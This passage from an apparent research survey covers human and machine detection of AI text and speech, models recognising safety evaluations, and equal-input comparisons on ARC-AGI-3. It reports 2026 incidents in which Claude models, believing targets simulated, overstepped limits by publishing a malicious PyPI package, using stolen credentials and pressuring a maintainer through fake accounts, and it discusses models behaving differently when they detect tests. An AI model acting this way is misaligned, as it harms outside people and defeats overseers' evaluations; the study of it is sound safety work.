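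These results are compatible with Pagan's, because BERT had trained on thousands of labelled replies from the models it was judging, while the participants saw only six pairs each and had no practice. Bouleimen's team also removed differences in length and structure that a classifier could have used. Their models were mostly much larger than Pagan's and wrote about subjects such as food and films instead of politics.

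Judges differ greatly in accuracy even on the same material. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier stage of the six-task study described at the start, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) asked people whether a person or a machine had written a picture's caption. People recognised 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine ones, an average of 57%. A simple classifier that never saw the pictures recognised 72% and 83%, an average of 78%. However, the researchers had trained the classifier on labelled captions and gave people no such training.

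Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, found that two automatic detectors were right 88% of the time, while people were much less accurate on the same texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on the same texts. They found that Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or machine text for human text, while an open-source detector did considerably worse.

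For some simulations, the figure for human judges is the relevant one. If researchers want to know how people react to an argument online, it may be enough that participants believe the simulated users are real. But faults that nobody notices can still change the outcome when researchers want to know how the argument would develop among real users. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that models that agree with one another too much could spoil a simulation of polarisation.

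### Eighteen ways to sound like a machine

A machine's voice can give it away even when its words don't. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to speech and answer aloud, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with them in English or Chinese, usually lasting 20 to 60 seconds. The systems kept saying they were assistants, so the researchers gave many of them a role, such as a mother hearing about a bad exam result. The researchers also told the systems not to mention their identity and discarded recordings in which a system did.

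The full set of 1,486 conversations also included 673 between two people and 144 in which text-to-speech programs read a script. In an online game, 397 players listened to conversations and decided whether the second speaker was human. They accepted real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They accepted the best speech-to-speech system as human 31% of the time.

The text-to-speech voices did better than most of the systems, at 26–38%, although they couldn't hold a conversation. They read scripts taken from real conversations or written by GPT-4o to imitate everyday talk. Li and colleagues infer that voice quality is only part of the problem, and that the systems also respond in ways people wouldn't.

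The researchers divided human-likeness into 18 dimensions in five groups. Thirty-six graduate students, who didn't know which speakers were machines, rated the speakers on each dimension from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like).

| Group | What the ratings showed about the machines |
|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | Memory, logic and pronunciation were close to human, but the systems were too precise and rarely said "um" |
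| Rhythm, intonation and stress | Pauses and pitch were too regular, and stress was weak or on the wrong word |
| Sounds of the body | There was little breathing or unsteadiness |
| Persona | The systems agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and spoke as if reading formal prose |
| Emotion | The words were rather flat, and the voice more so |

These giveaways are specific enough to guide repairs. A company whose system stresses the wrong words would gain little from improving its memory.

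But the method of rating makes some of the details doubtful. Three experts reviewed the students' ratings and changed 29% of them, by about two points on average. Unlike the students, the experts knew which speakers were machines. This may have led them to hear mechanical rhythm where there was none, so a low score for rhythm may partly reflect what they knew about the speaker.

The test also couldn't detect faults in handling interruptions. Li and colleagues had removed many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt, and had evened out the pauses between speakers. Both steps made the comparison fairer to the machines. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), a benchmark study of French speech, describes newer systems that can listen and talk at once, and reports that tests for them now cover interruptions, pauses and the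 small sounds people make to show they are listening.

### Machines as judges of speech

Li and colleagues then asked nine AI models that accept audio to judge the recordings. On average the models were right 45% of the time, compared with 73% for people. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

These figures are hard to interpret because two-thirds of the test recordings had a machine as the second speaker. A judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models. The last column of the next table corrects for this by weighting human and machine speakers equally, so guessing scores 50%.

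| Judge | Human speakers | Speech-to-speech systems | Scripted voices | All recordings | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 84% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 73% | 58% | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 96% | 27% | 1% | 41% | 55% |
| Average of nine models | 62% | 40% | 31% | 45% | 49% |

When human and machine speakers were weighted equally, the average model scored at chance. It scored below 50% on the full set only because most speakers were machines and it tended to answer "human". Unlike GPT-3.5 on text transcripts, it wasn't reversing the labels.

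The researchers next trained a judge of their own, in two steps, on top of the open audio model Qwen2.5-Omni. The first step predicts the 18 ratings. For each dimension k, the judge computes a number z_k from the recording, and

probability of a rating of i or lower = σ(cᵢ − z_k),

where σ converts any number into a probability and the cᵢ are cut-points between neighbouring ratings. Increasing z_k makes high, human-like ratings more probable. The second step multiplies each z_k by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "human" or "machine" according to the total.

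Because the second step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each dimension contributed to a verdict. In one recording, excessive agreement and overly steady pronunciation counted towards "machine" and outweighed the speaker's accurate pronunciation. In another, good memory and accurate pronunciation led the judge to mistake a machine for a person.

Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 96%, though the judge's scores on the three kinds of recording average 95%. The judge recognised 93% of the scripted voices, a kind of recording absent from its training. When the researchers trained the same audio model to give only a verdict, its accuracy was 57%, so learning the ratings first helped a lot.

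The experts' revisions also improved accuracy. Without them, it was 88%, and on one collection of noisy telephone calls it fell from 98% to 63%. The judge wasn't given the answers for the test recordings, so its accuracy is still good evidence that it can detect these systems. But if the revised ratings partly reflected the answers, the judge may have learned to lower a speaker's score for rhythm because the speaker sounded like a machine in some other way, which would make its explanations less trustworthy than its verdicts.

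Other speech researchers have also had to build their own judges. In *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2026) found that existing programs that score how natural speech sounds agreed poorly with people's ratings of whole conversations, and sometimes ranked the conversations in roughly the opposite order. Many of those programs were built to score a single speaker's sentences. Xu and colleagues trained a model on two-sided conversations, and it did much better.

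### What a feature's importance can prove

After Pagan's repairs, average word length became the random forest's most important feature on all three platforms. Importance is usually a share of a fixed total, so when one feature stops being useful, the others' shares grow. The change in ranking therefore can't show that the repairs made the models use longer words.

Suppose hashtags account for 40% of the importance and word length for 10%. If a repair makes hashtags useless and changes nothing else, word length's share rises to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%, even though word lengths are the same. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is relative, but also write that optimisation moves the signature of AI authorship to new features. Comparing the word lengths themselves before and after the repair would show whether that happened.

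A feature can also seem important because it correlates with another. Many swear words are short, so a model that never swears may have both a low toxicity score and a higher average word length. A random forest could use either to recognise it. If the developer then made the model use shorter words, the lack of swear words would still give it away.

Sometimes no single feature explains a judge's success. Zhang and colleagues compared human and machine answers on punctuation, parts of speech, and the length and frequency of words, and found that none of these clearly separated the two. Their classifiers were still better than people at telling whether a human or a machine had written captions and word associations, presumably because they used combinations of features that are hard to name.

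People's own explanations are no more reliable. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed comments from the 58 participants who were best at spotting machine discussions. Most mentioned style, often saying that the machines were too formal, but 14% mentioned the length of the replies, which the researchers had kept about equal. The researchers suggest that the machines said less in the same number of words, so participants may have noticed a real difference and described it as length.

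A better test is to change the feature and run the judge again. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a language model rewrote machine text to sound more human. The vocabulary became more varied, but the RoBERTa classifier usually still gave the text high scores, so a narrow vocabulary can't have been the main thing it detected. RoBERTa also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written, which suggests that it may have been reacting to formality. This test has a flaw too, because a machine did the rewriting and could have added new signs of machine authorship. In a similar check on commercial web pages, *SlopShape* (2026) found that a detector based on page structure still worked after rewording.

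Pagan's selection from 20 replies comes close to such a test. The random forest chose replies using only readable features, and the accuracy of BERT, a different classifier, fell by 5–10 points. This is decent evidence that BERT had relied partly on these features as a group. It doesn't show which of them mattered, and BERT's remaining accuracy must come largely from something else.

### Should an assistant sound human?

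All 18 of Li's dimensions run from machine-like to human-like, and the machine-like end includes precise answers, very clear pronunciation and well-organised speech. Someone asking which platform a train leaves from wants all of these. An assistant that spoke less clearly and hedged when it knew the answer would be rated more human-like but be less useful.

The same list includes faults that would matter in any assistant, such as agreeing with everything the user says or stressing the wrong word. It is therefore useful to developers who decide item by item what to fix, but optimising for the whole list would be a mistake. Toxicity is the clearest example, because a simulation of political arguments needs users who are sometimes abusive, but hardly anyone wants an abusive assistant.

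Human-likeness is also a poor guide to whether a system is right. Zhang and colleagues imagine a picture of a dog so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. A program that also answers "wolf" imitates people well but is wrong. In their captioning task, the model GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard quality measures, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between speech systems' reasoning scores and how often they passed for human, but the comparison included only four systems, so it is very weak evidence.

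Zhang and colleagues defend imitation for cases where people want a machine's answers to match human ones, such as reproducing an expert's decisions. Their argument is convincing when the expert's judgment is the only standard available, as it may be in grading an essay. When the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with many medical diagnoses, developers can measure accuracy directly and avoid copying the expert's mistakes.

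To pass for human, a system must also hide that it is a machine. Callers may want to know that they are talking to a machine, and a voice assistant could tell them so and still speak with natural rhythm and stress. The researchers in Li's experiment would have discarded any recording in which the assistant disclosed this.

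## Models that judge whether they face a real user or a test

Before releasing an AI model, developers test it in invented situations where a script or another model plays the user. A model that detects the test may behave differently than it would with real people. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" in one such test. The model made similar remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the remarks as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

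Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It isn't quite a reverse Turing test, because the model isn't judging whether it faces a human. A company's email-sorting program can be a real user, and a person typing trick questions can be a tester. Another difference is that when a model correctly recognises a test, the fault is usually in the test, and the developers need to fix it.

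### How well models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, asking nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. The score, like the accuracy on pairs in Inverse Turing Bench, is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Under the same bell-curve model, 0.83 on pairs corresponds to about 75% accuracy on single transcripts.

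Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark from 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, mostly chats and coding sessions that people had shared. The judge reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it. If v is 1 for an answer that points to a test and 0 for one that points to real use, the transcript's score over K questions is

P(eval) = (v₁ + … + v_K) ÷ K.

Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the full benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

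Some of the questions are directly about whether the transcript is a test. Others are about signs of one, such as whether the user already seems to know what a good answer looks like. Answers to different questions can reveal different faults in the same benchmark. On GDPval, a set of tasks taken from real occupations, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the purpose was to measure the model, but when asked where the transcript came from, it usually answered that it came from a test. Apparently the work looked worth doing, but something about how it was presented showed that it was a test.

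Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations, so any high score meant the judge had mistaken a real conversation for a test. Conversations in which Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. If a benchmark's real transcripts came mostly from Claude and its tests mostly from GPT, judges would therefore look better at recognising tests than they are. Replacing as many as the last nine messages with the judge's own writing didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend taking the real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

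Asking a model about a transcript may also prompt it to recognise a test it would otherwise miss. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting spontaneous remarks gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Repairing the test

Anthropic released a testing tool called Petri in October 2025 because researchers can't examine every behaviour of a new model by hand. One language model, the auditor, improvises a scenario from a short brief. It plays the user and makes up the results when the model under test tries to search a file or send an email. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for faults such as deceiving the user.

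Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a new realism judge, which reads each message before the auditor sends it and compares it with what might plausibly happen in real use. If the message seems implausible, the judge sends it back to be rewritten, so the model under test never sees the original.

The judge has to ignore some signs of a test. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the task itself from clues in its surroundings, a distinction it borrows from the UK AI Security Institute. A scenario may need to give the model unusual authority or conflicting goals to test how the model handles them, but it doesn't need users who behave oddly, tools that give inconsistent results, or an obviously planted opportunity for wrongdoing. The boundary isn't always clear, and the judge sometimes flags too much or too little.

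The researchers also rewrote the briefs by hand. The auditor had been filling gaps in vague briefs with unlikely details, so the researchers added specific names, places and background. They also removed statements that nobody was supervising the model, made the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler, and moved them later in the conversation.

The new briefs alone reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 21.7%, the realism judge alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. If the two worked independently, the expected combined drop would be 1 − (0.783 × 0.628), or about 51%. The measured drop is close to that, which suggests that the judge and the new briefs mostly removed different clues.

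About half of the remarks remained after the repairs, and recognition that the models didn't voice may have fallen by less. Anthropic expects that the repairs reduced this unspoken recognition somewhat but has no firm evidence. The repairs also led several models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which now appeared among ordinary material late in the conversation. An apparent improvement in behaviour can therefore mean that the test no longer measures that behaviour.

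### More realistic users, equally artificial conversations

The simulated user is an obvious part to improve. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports an attempt based on WildChat, a collection of messages that real people sent to chatbots. The researchers trained some base models to write similar messages and gave others many examples to imitate, until the generated messages were harder to distinguish from real ones. They then had Petri's auditor use such a model to write its messages in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

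The single messages became more realistic, but the complete conversations were still just as easy to recognise as tests. The study attributes this to the harmful nature of the scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations developed over several turns. A developer who checked only single messages would have concluded that the repair had worked.

Borrowing more than the user's style worked better. In another study, which tested whether a model cheats on coding tasks, Anthropic took instructions, tool descriptions and program code from real deployments and gave them to the auditor. A judge then compared test transcripts with real ones. The share of comparisons in which the test seemed more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Such measurements are delicate because the verdict can depend on which transcript the judge reads first.

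The models cheated about as often as before. Perhaps recognising the test had never influenced them much in these tasks. The tests may also have remained recognisable enough to influence them, since the judge still chose the real transcript about two-thirds of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute built an environment on top of Petri that imitates a coding agent inside an AI company, and found that models said they might be in a test much less often than in Petri itself. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, the latest version of Petri can run a test with the model's actual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs.

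### Real systems taken for a simulation

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and mistook real systems for part of a test. Anthropic announced in July that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and it disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, which ask a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

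In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that programmers install most Python software from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic later tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. The original model's reasoning had clearly identified the system as real at only three points, about 1% of its actions.

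The comparison is somewhat unfair because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original figure counts unprompted remarks. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they paused the original run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers shortly after choosing its plan, but in hardly any by the time it published the package. Evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime, so the model seems to have been biased and not just inattentive.

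The false instruction excuses only part of the mistake. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how much likelier each clue is if the system is real, multiplied together).

Suppose the instruction leaves only a 1% chance that the system is real, or odds of 1 to 99. If each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven clues multiply the odds by 128 and make "real" the better guess. A perfect copy of the internet should start with very low odds because hardly anyone could build one, even though it would explain all the clues. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model decided that it was inside such a copy.

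A model should also stop attacking a system that might be real, even if it thinks the system probably isn't. When questioners got Mythos 5 to admit some chance of real harm, such as 10%, and asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Correcting the model's verdict changed its behavior surprisingly little. The researchers returned to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package and added evidence that the internet was real. It then said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It abandoned the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its mistaken belief therefore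 can't fully explain what it did.

The other models had different faults. The research model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional one. It was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Opus 4.7 needed to check what it had permission to do, and better judgment about what is real would not have helped it.

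In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

### The British replays

In July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

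Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet. On long tasks a model works from a summary of its work so far, and the researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped the model and asked it, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

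When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. Its most common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also have. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although the date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real, though a model that was merely careless should have made some mistakes in that direction too.

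They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises that offered a chance to attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
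| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well on a pass/fail basis, but this could be misleading because the last column shows that GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reached its text limit before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

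The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they much more often raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models improved because they have better values or because they recognised the test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic, which gives more credit to training. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that adding exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is some evidence for its view, but a model might recognise that test too. In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions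 in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Suspicion can distort a test result in either direction. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may be unusually careful, which makes it look too good. If instead it thinks its targets don't exist, it may be more careless than it would be with real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do outside a simulation.

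Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that nothing is real. Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was not real, and OpenAI has found that 0.76% of its real internal traffic included models reasoning that they were in a simulation.

### Can tests become realistic enough?

More realistic tests help. Some of the clues that Petri's realism judge removed were plain mistakes, such as a simulated tool contradicting itself, and fixing those has no downside. But newer models have generally recognised tests more accurately than older ones, so a test that seems realistic to today's models may not seem realistic to next year's. Improving a test until one particular judge accepts it also risks tailoring it to that judge's blind spots, as happened with the simulated user UserLM-2.0.

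Some clues will remain even if every detail of a test is realistic, because tests contain opportunities to do harm much more often than ordinary work does. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a test, and an agent comes across unguarded administrator passwords in one test out of ten but only one real session out of 100,000. Among 100 million sessions, about 10,000 tests and 1,000 real sessions would contain such passwords. An agent that found passwords and knew these rates could conclude, with odds of ten to one, that it was in a test. Developers could remove this clue by testing only everyday situations, but then they wouldn't learn how the agent behaves in dangerous ones.

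Realistic tests also have a drawback, which the 2026 incidents highlight. A model that has seen many simulations closely resembling the real internet has more reason to suppose that the next realistic system is also a simulation. Nobody has shown that this caused the incidents, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. Still, making tests harder to recognise can't by itself teach a model to be careful when it is unsure.

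It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In Petri 2.0, most models misbehaved about as often after the repairs as before. Anthropic's reports on some of its later models found that Claude misbehaved more when researchers reduced its awareness of being tested, while studies of other companies' models have linked lower awareness with less worrying behaviour. A developer therefore can't use a realism score to determine whether a model's good results would carry over to real use.

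A more direct approach is to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. The British and Anthropic teams did this by editing transcripts. When researchers have access to a model's inner workings, they can instead strengthen or weaken the internal signals associated with being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this altered safety-related behaviour. Showing that a model acts the same way under either belief is more useful than showing that it behaves well when it fails to notice a test.

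Editing transcripts works only if the model takes the edited version as real. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the replayed incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

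## Giving a person the machine's input

A test can also mislead when the system never receives the information it needs. To check for this, an experimenter can put a person in the machine's place, with only the information and actions available to the machine. Suppose a program diagnoses patients from their blood results and is often wrong. If good doctors are wrong just as often when they see only those results, the program's errors don't show that it reasons badly.

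A few writers also call this a reverse Turing test, although no machine judges anyone. "Equal-input test" is a clearer name. It still counts as diagnostic use because it helps developers separate a system's faults from faults in its input. Retraining may fix a program that reasons badly, but it can't add information missing from the input, such as a symptom that doesn't show up in a blood test.

### Splitting the blame

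There is a limit to how well anyone can diagnose from a given input x. The best policy is to name the likeliest disease each time, so

best possible accuracy = Σ P(x) × (probability of the likeliest disease given x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Nobody can calculate this for real patients, but a doctor who works only from x provides a lower bound.

In a hypothetical example, doctors who examine their patients are right 90% of the time, and a program that sees only blood results is right 70% of the time. The experimenter gives doctors the blood results alone. If their accuracy falls to 72%, missing information could explain nearly all of the program's shortfall. If they are still right 88% of the time, the blood results contain enough information for that accuracy, and the program could improve by at least 18 points.

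The 88% result would be stronger evidence than the 72% one because a low score, like a judge's low accuracy, doesn't show that nobody could do better. A program might find patterns that doctors have never learned to look for.

### Equal limits

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for the machine's particular limits. His argument, as *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises it, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is how it uses that knowledge on one occasion. A system can fail at something it is competent to do because of some unrelated limit, and it can succeed without competence. One way to allow for a machine's limits is to impose the same limits on people.

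Zhou and Firestone gave people a machine's input in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). Image-recognition programs sometimes label a patch of coloured static as, say, a robin. A person would call it static, but the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels that may not include static. Zhou and Firestone therefore gave people labels to choose from and asked which one a machine had picked. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people chose the machine's label more often than chance.

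Some of the apparent difference between people and machines therefore came from the answers each was allowed to give. The result doesn't show that people and machines see the images alike, because a person can predict a machine's mistake without making the same mistake. When there are only two labels, a person can also beat chance by picking the less absurd one.

The scoring has to match as well. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations in Synthetic Visual Reasoning* (2019) discusses a test in which people and programs sort pictures of shapes by a hidden rule. The original researchers counted a person as successful after seven correct answers in a row, but they reported a program's accuracy over all the test pictures. A 2016 study converted the human figure by assuming that successful people never make mistakes and everyone else guesses. If β is the share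 of people who succeed, then

human accuracy = (1 + β) ÷ 2.

If 80% of people succeed, this gives 90%, so a program with 90% accuracy appears to match them. The 2019 paper instead calculates how often the program would pass the human version. A program with 90% accuracy and independent errors has about a 93% chance of getting seven in a row right somewhere in 20 pictures, well above the 80% success rate for people.

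### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded. The games come with no stated rules or goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the model receives a list of legal actions and a 64×64 grid of numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours. To score 100%, the model must finish every level in no more actions than a human baseline.

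In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The setups differ in what the model can remember. A model normally reasons in private before each move. The standard setup lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not this private reasoning. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

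OpenAI had tried both changes in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after it scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the researchers read the model's attempts and at first thought it wasn't very bright. They then noticed that it had to work out the game again at every move, and that the official setup deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

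Anyone who diagnoses a model by reading its failures risks blaming the model for a problem in the setup. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 replays to learn how two models went wrong. Replays can show that a model keeps losing track of its plan, but the setup may have deleted the plan.

An equal-input test might have revealed the problem sooner. A person playing under the standard conditions would forget every thought after each move and have only notes to rely on. ARC Prize's human testers kept their ordinary memories, although they had no scratch pad. The adapted setup is therefore closer to the testers' conditions, at least in terms of memory.

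ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detailed results for the version released in September. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

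Effort hardly mattered in the adapted setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did 34 points better there with no reasoning effort than in the standard setup with the maximum. In the standard setup, extra effort usually helped, perhaps because the model had to keep rediscovering things it had already worked out. (The low score at low effort doesn't fit this pattern.)

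Since the model and the games were the same, the gap shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules of games that it fails in the standard setup. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the adapted setup combines them. It also doesn't mean that the setup explains every low score, since GPT-5.6 Sol had both changes in July and still reached only 38.3%.

The 70.3% score also measures a useful skill, since a model in the standard setup has to decide what will matter later and write it down. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It argues that a future general AI should be able to cope with the standard conditions, and that a common interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies.

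But a common interface doesn't limit every model equally. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in view, so discarding that reasoning may hurt them more than it hurts models trained differently. The ranking depends on the setup. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, whereas ARC Prize's headline results list it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

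Comparisons over time have the same problem. TNW admits that its own coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Removing a handicap or adding help

If a change of setup can raise a score this much, testers need a rule for which changes are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. He rules out a setup that was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

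The system built by Zeng and colleagues shows how much a setup can raise a score. The model writes each game's rules as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, but reached 95.35% on the public games with this system. Part of that gain came from rerunning any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and keeping the better result.

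The equal-input test differs slightly from Chollet's criterion. Retained reasoning gives the model something that human players already had, whereas a code interpreter and a second attempt give it advantages they lacked, even if every customer can use them. A score with tools still has value, because people who use these models at work will often give them tools. ARC Prize describes such a score as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and a fair human comparison would give people the same tools.

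Philosophers have tried to define what such scores are evidence for. *Just aware enough* cites a 2024 proposal by Harding and Sharadin that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The success must also not be a coincidence, which rules out memorised answers. If discarding GPT-6.2's reasoning makes the conditions inappropriate, its failures in the standard setup don't count against its ability to work out the games. But experimenters still have to decide which conditions are appropriate, and that was the point in dispute.

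### Which people, and how well they tried

Scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3 requires more than matching an average person. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Suppose ten people try a level, four give up, and the others need 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 actions. The baseline is 45, and only three of the ten beat it.

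OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is close to that figure but far below a human baseline of 100%. OpenAI has an interest in the more favorable comparison, but the 100% baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, so a gap between the two human figures is to be expected.

The comparison also depends on people's motivation. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. This rewarded them for finishing games but not for saving actions, so some may have used more actions than they needed. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. People might have narrowed that lead if ARC Prize had paid them for using fewer actions.

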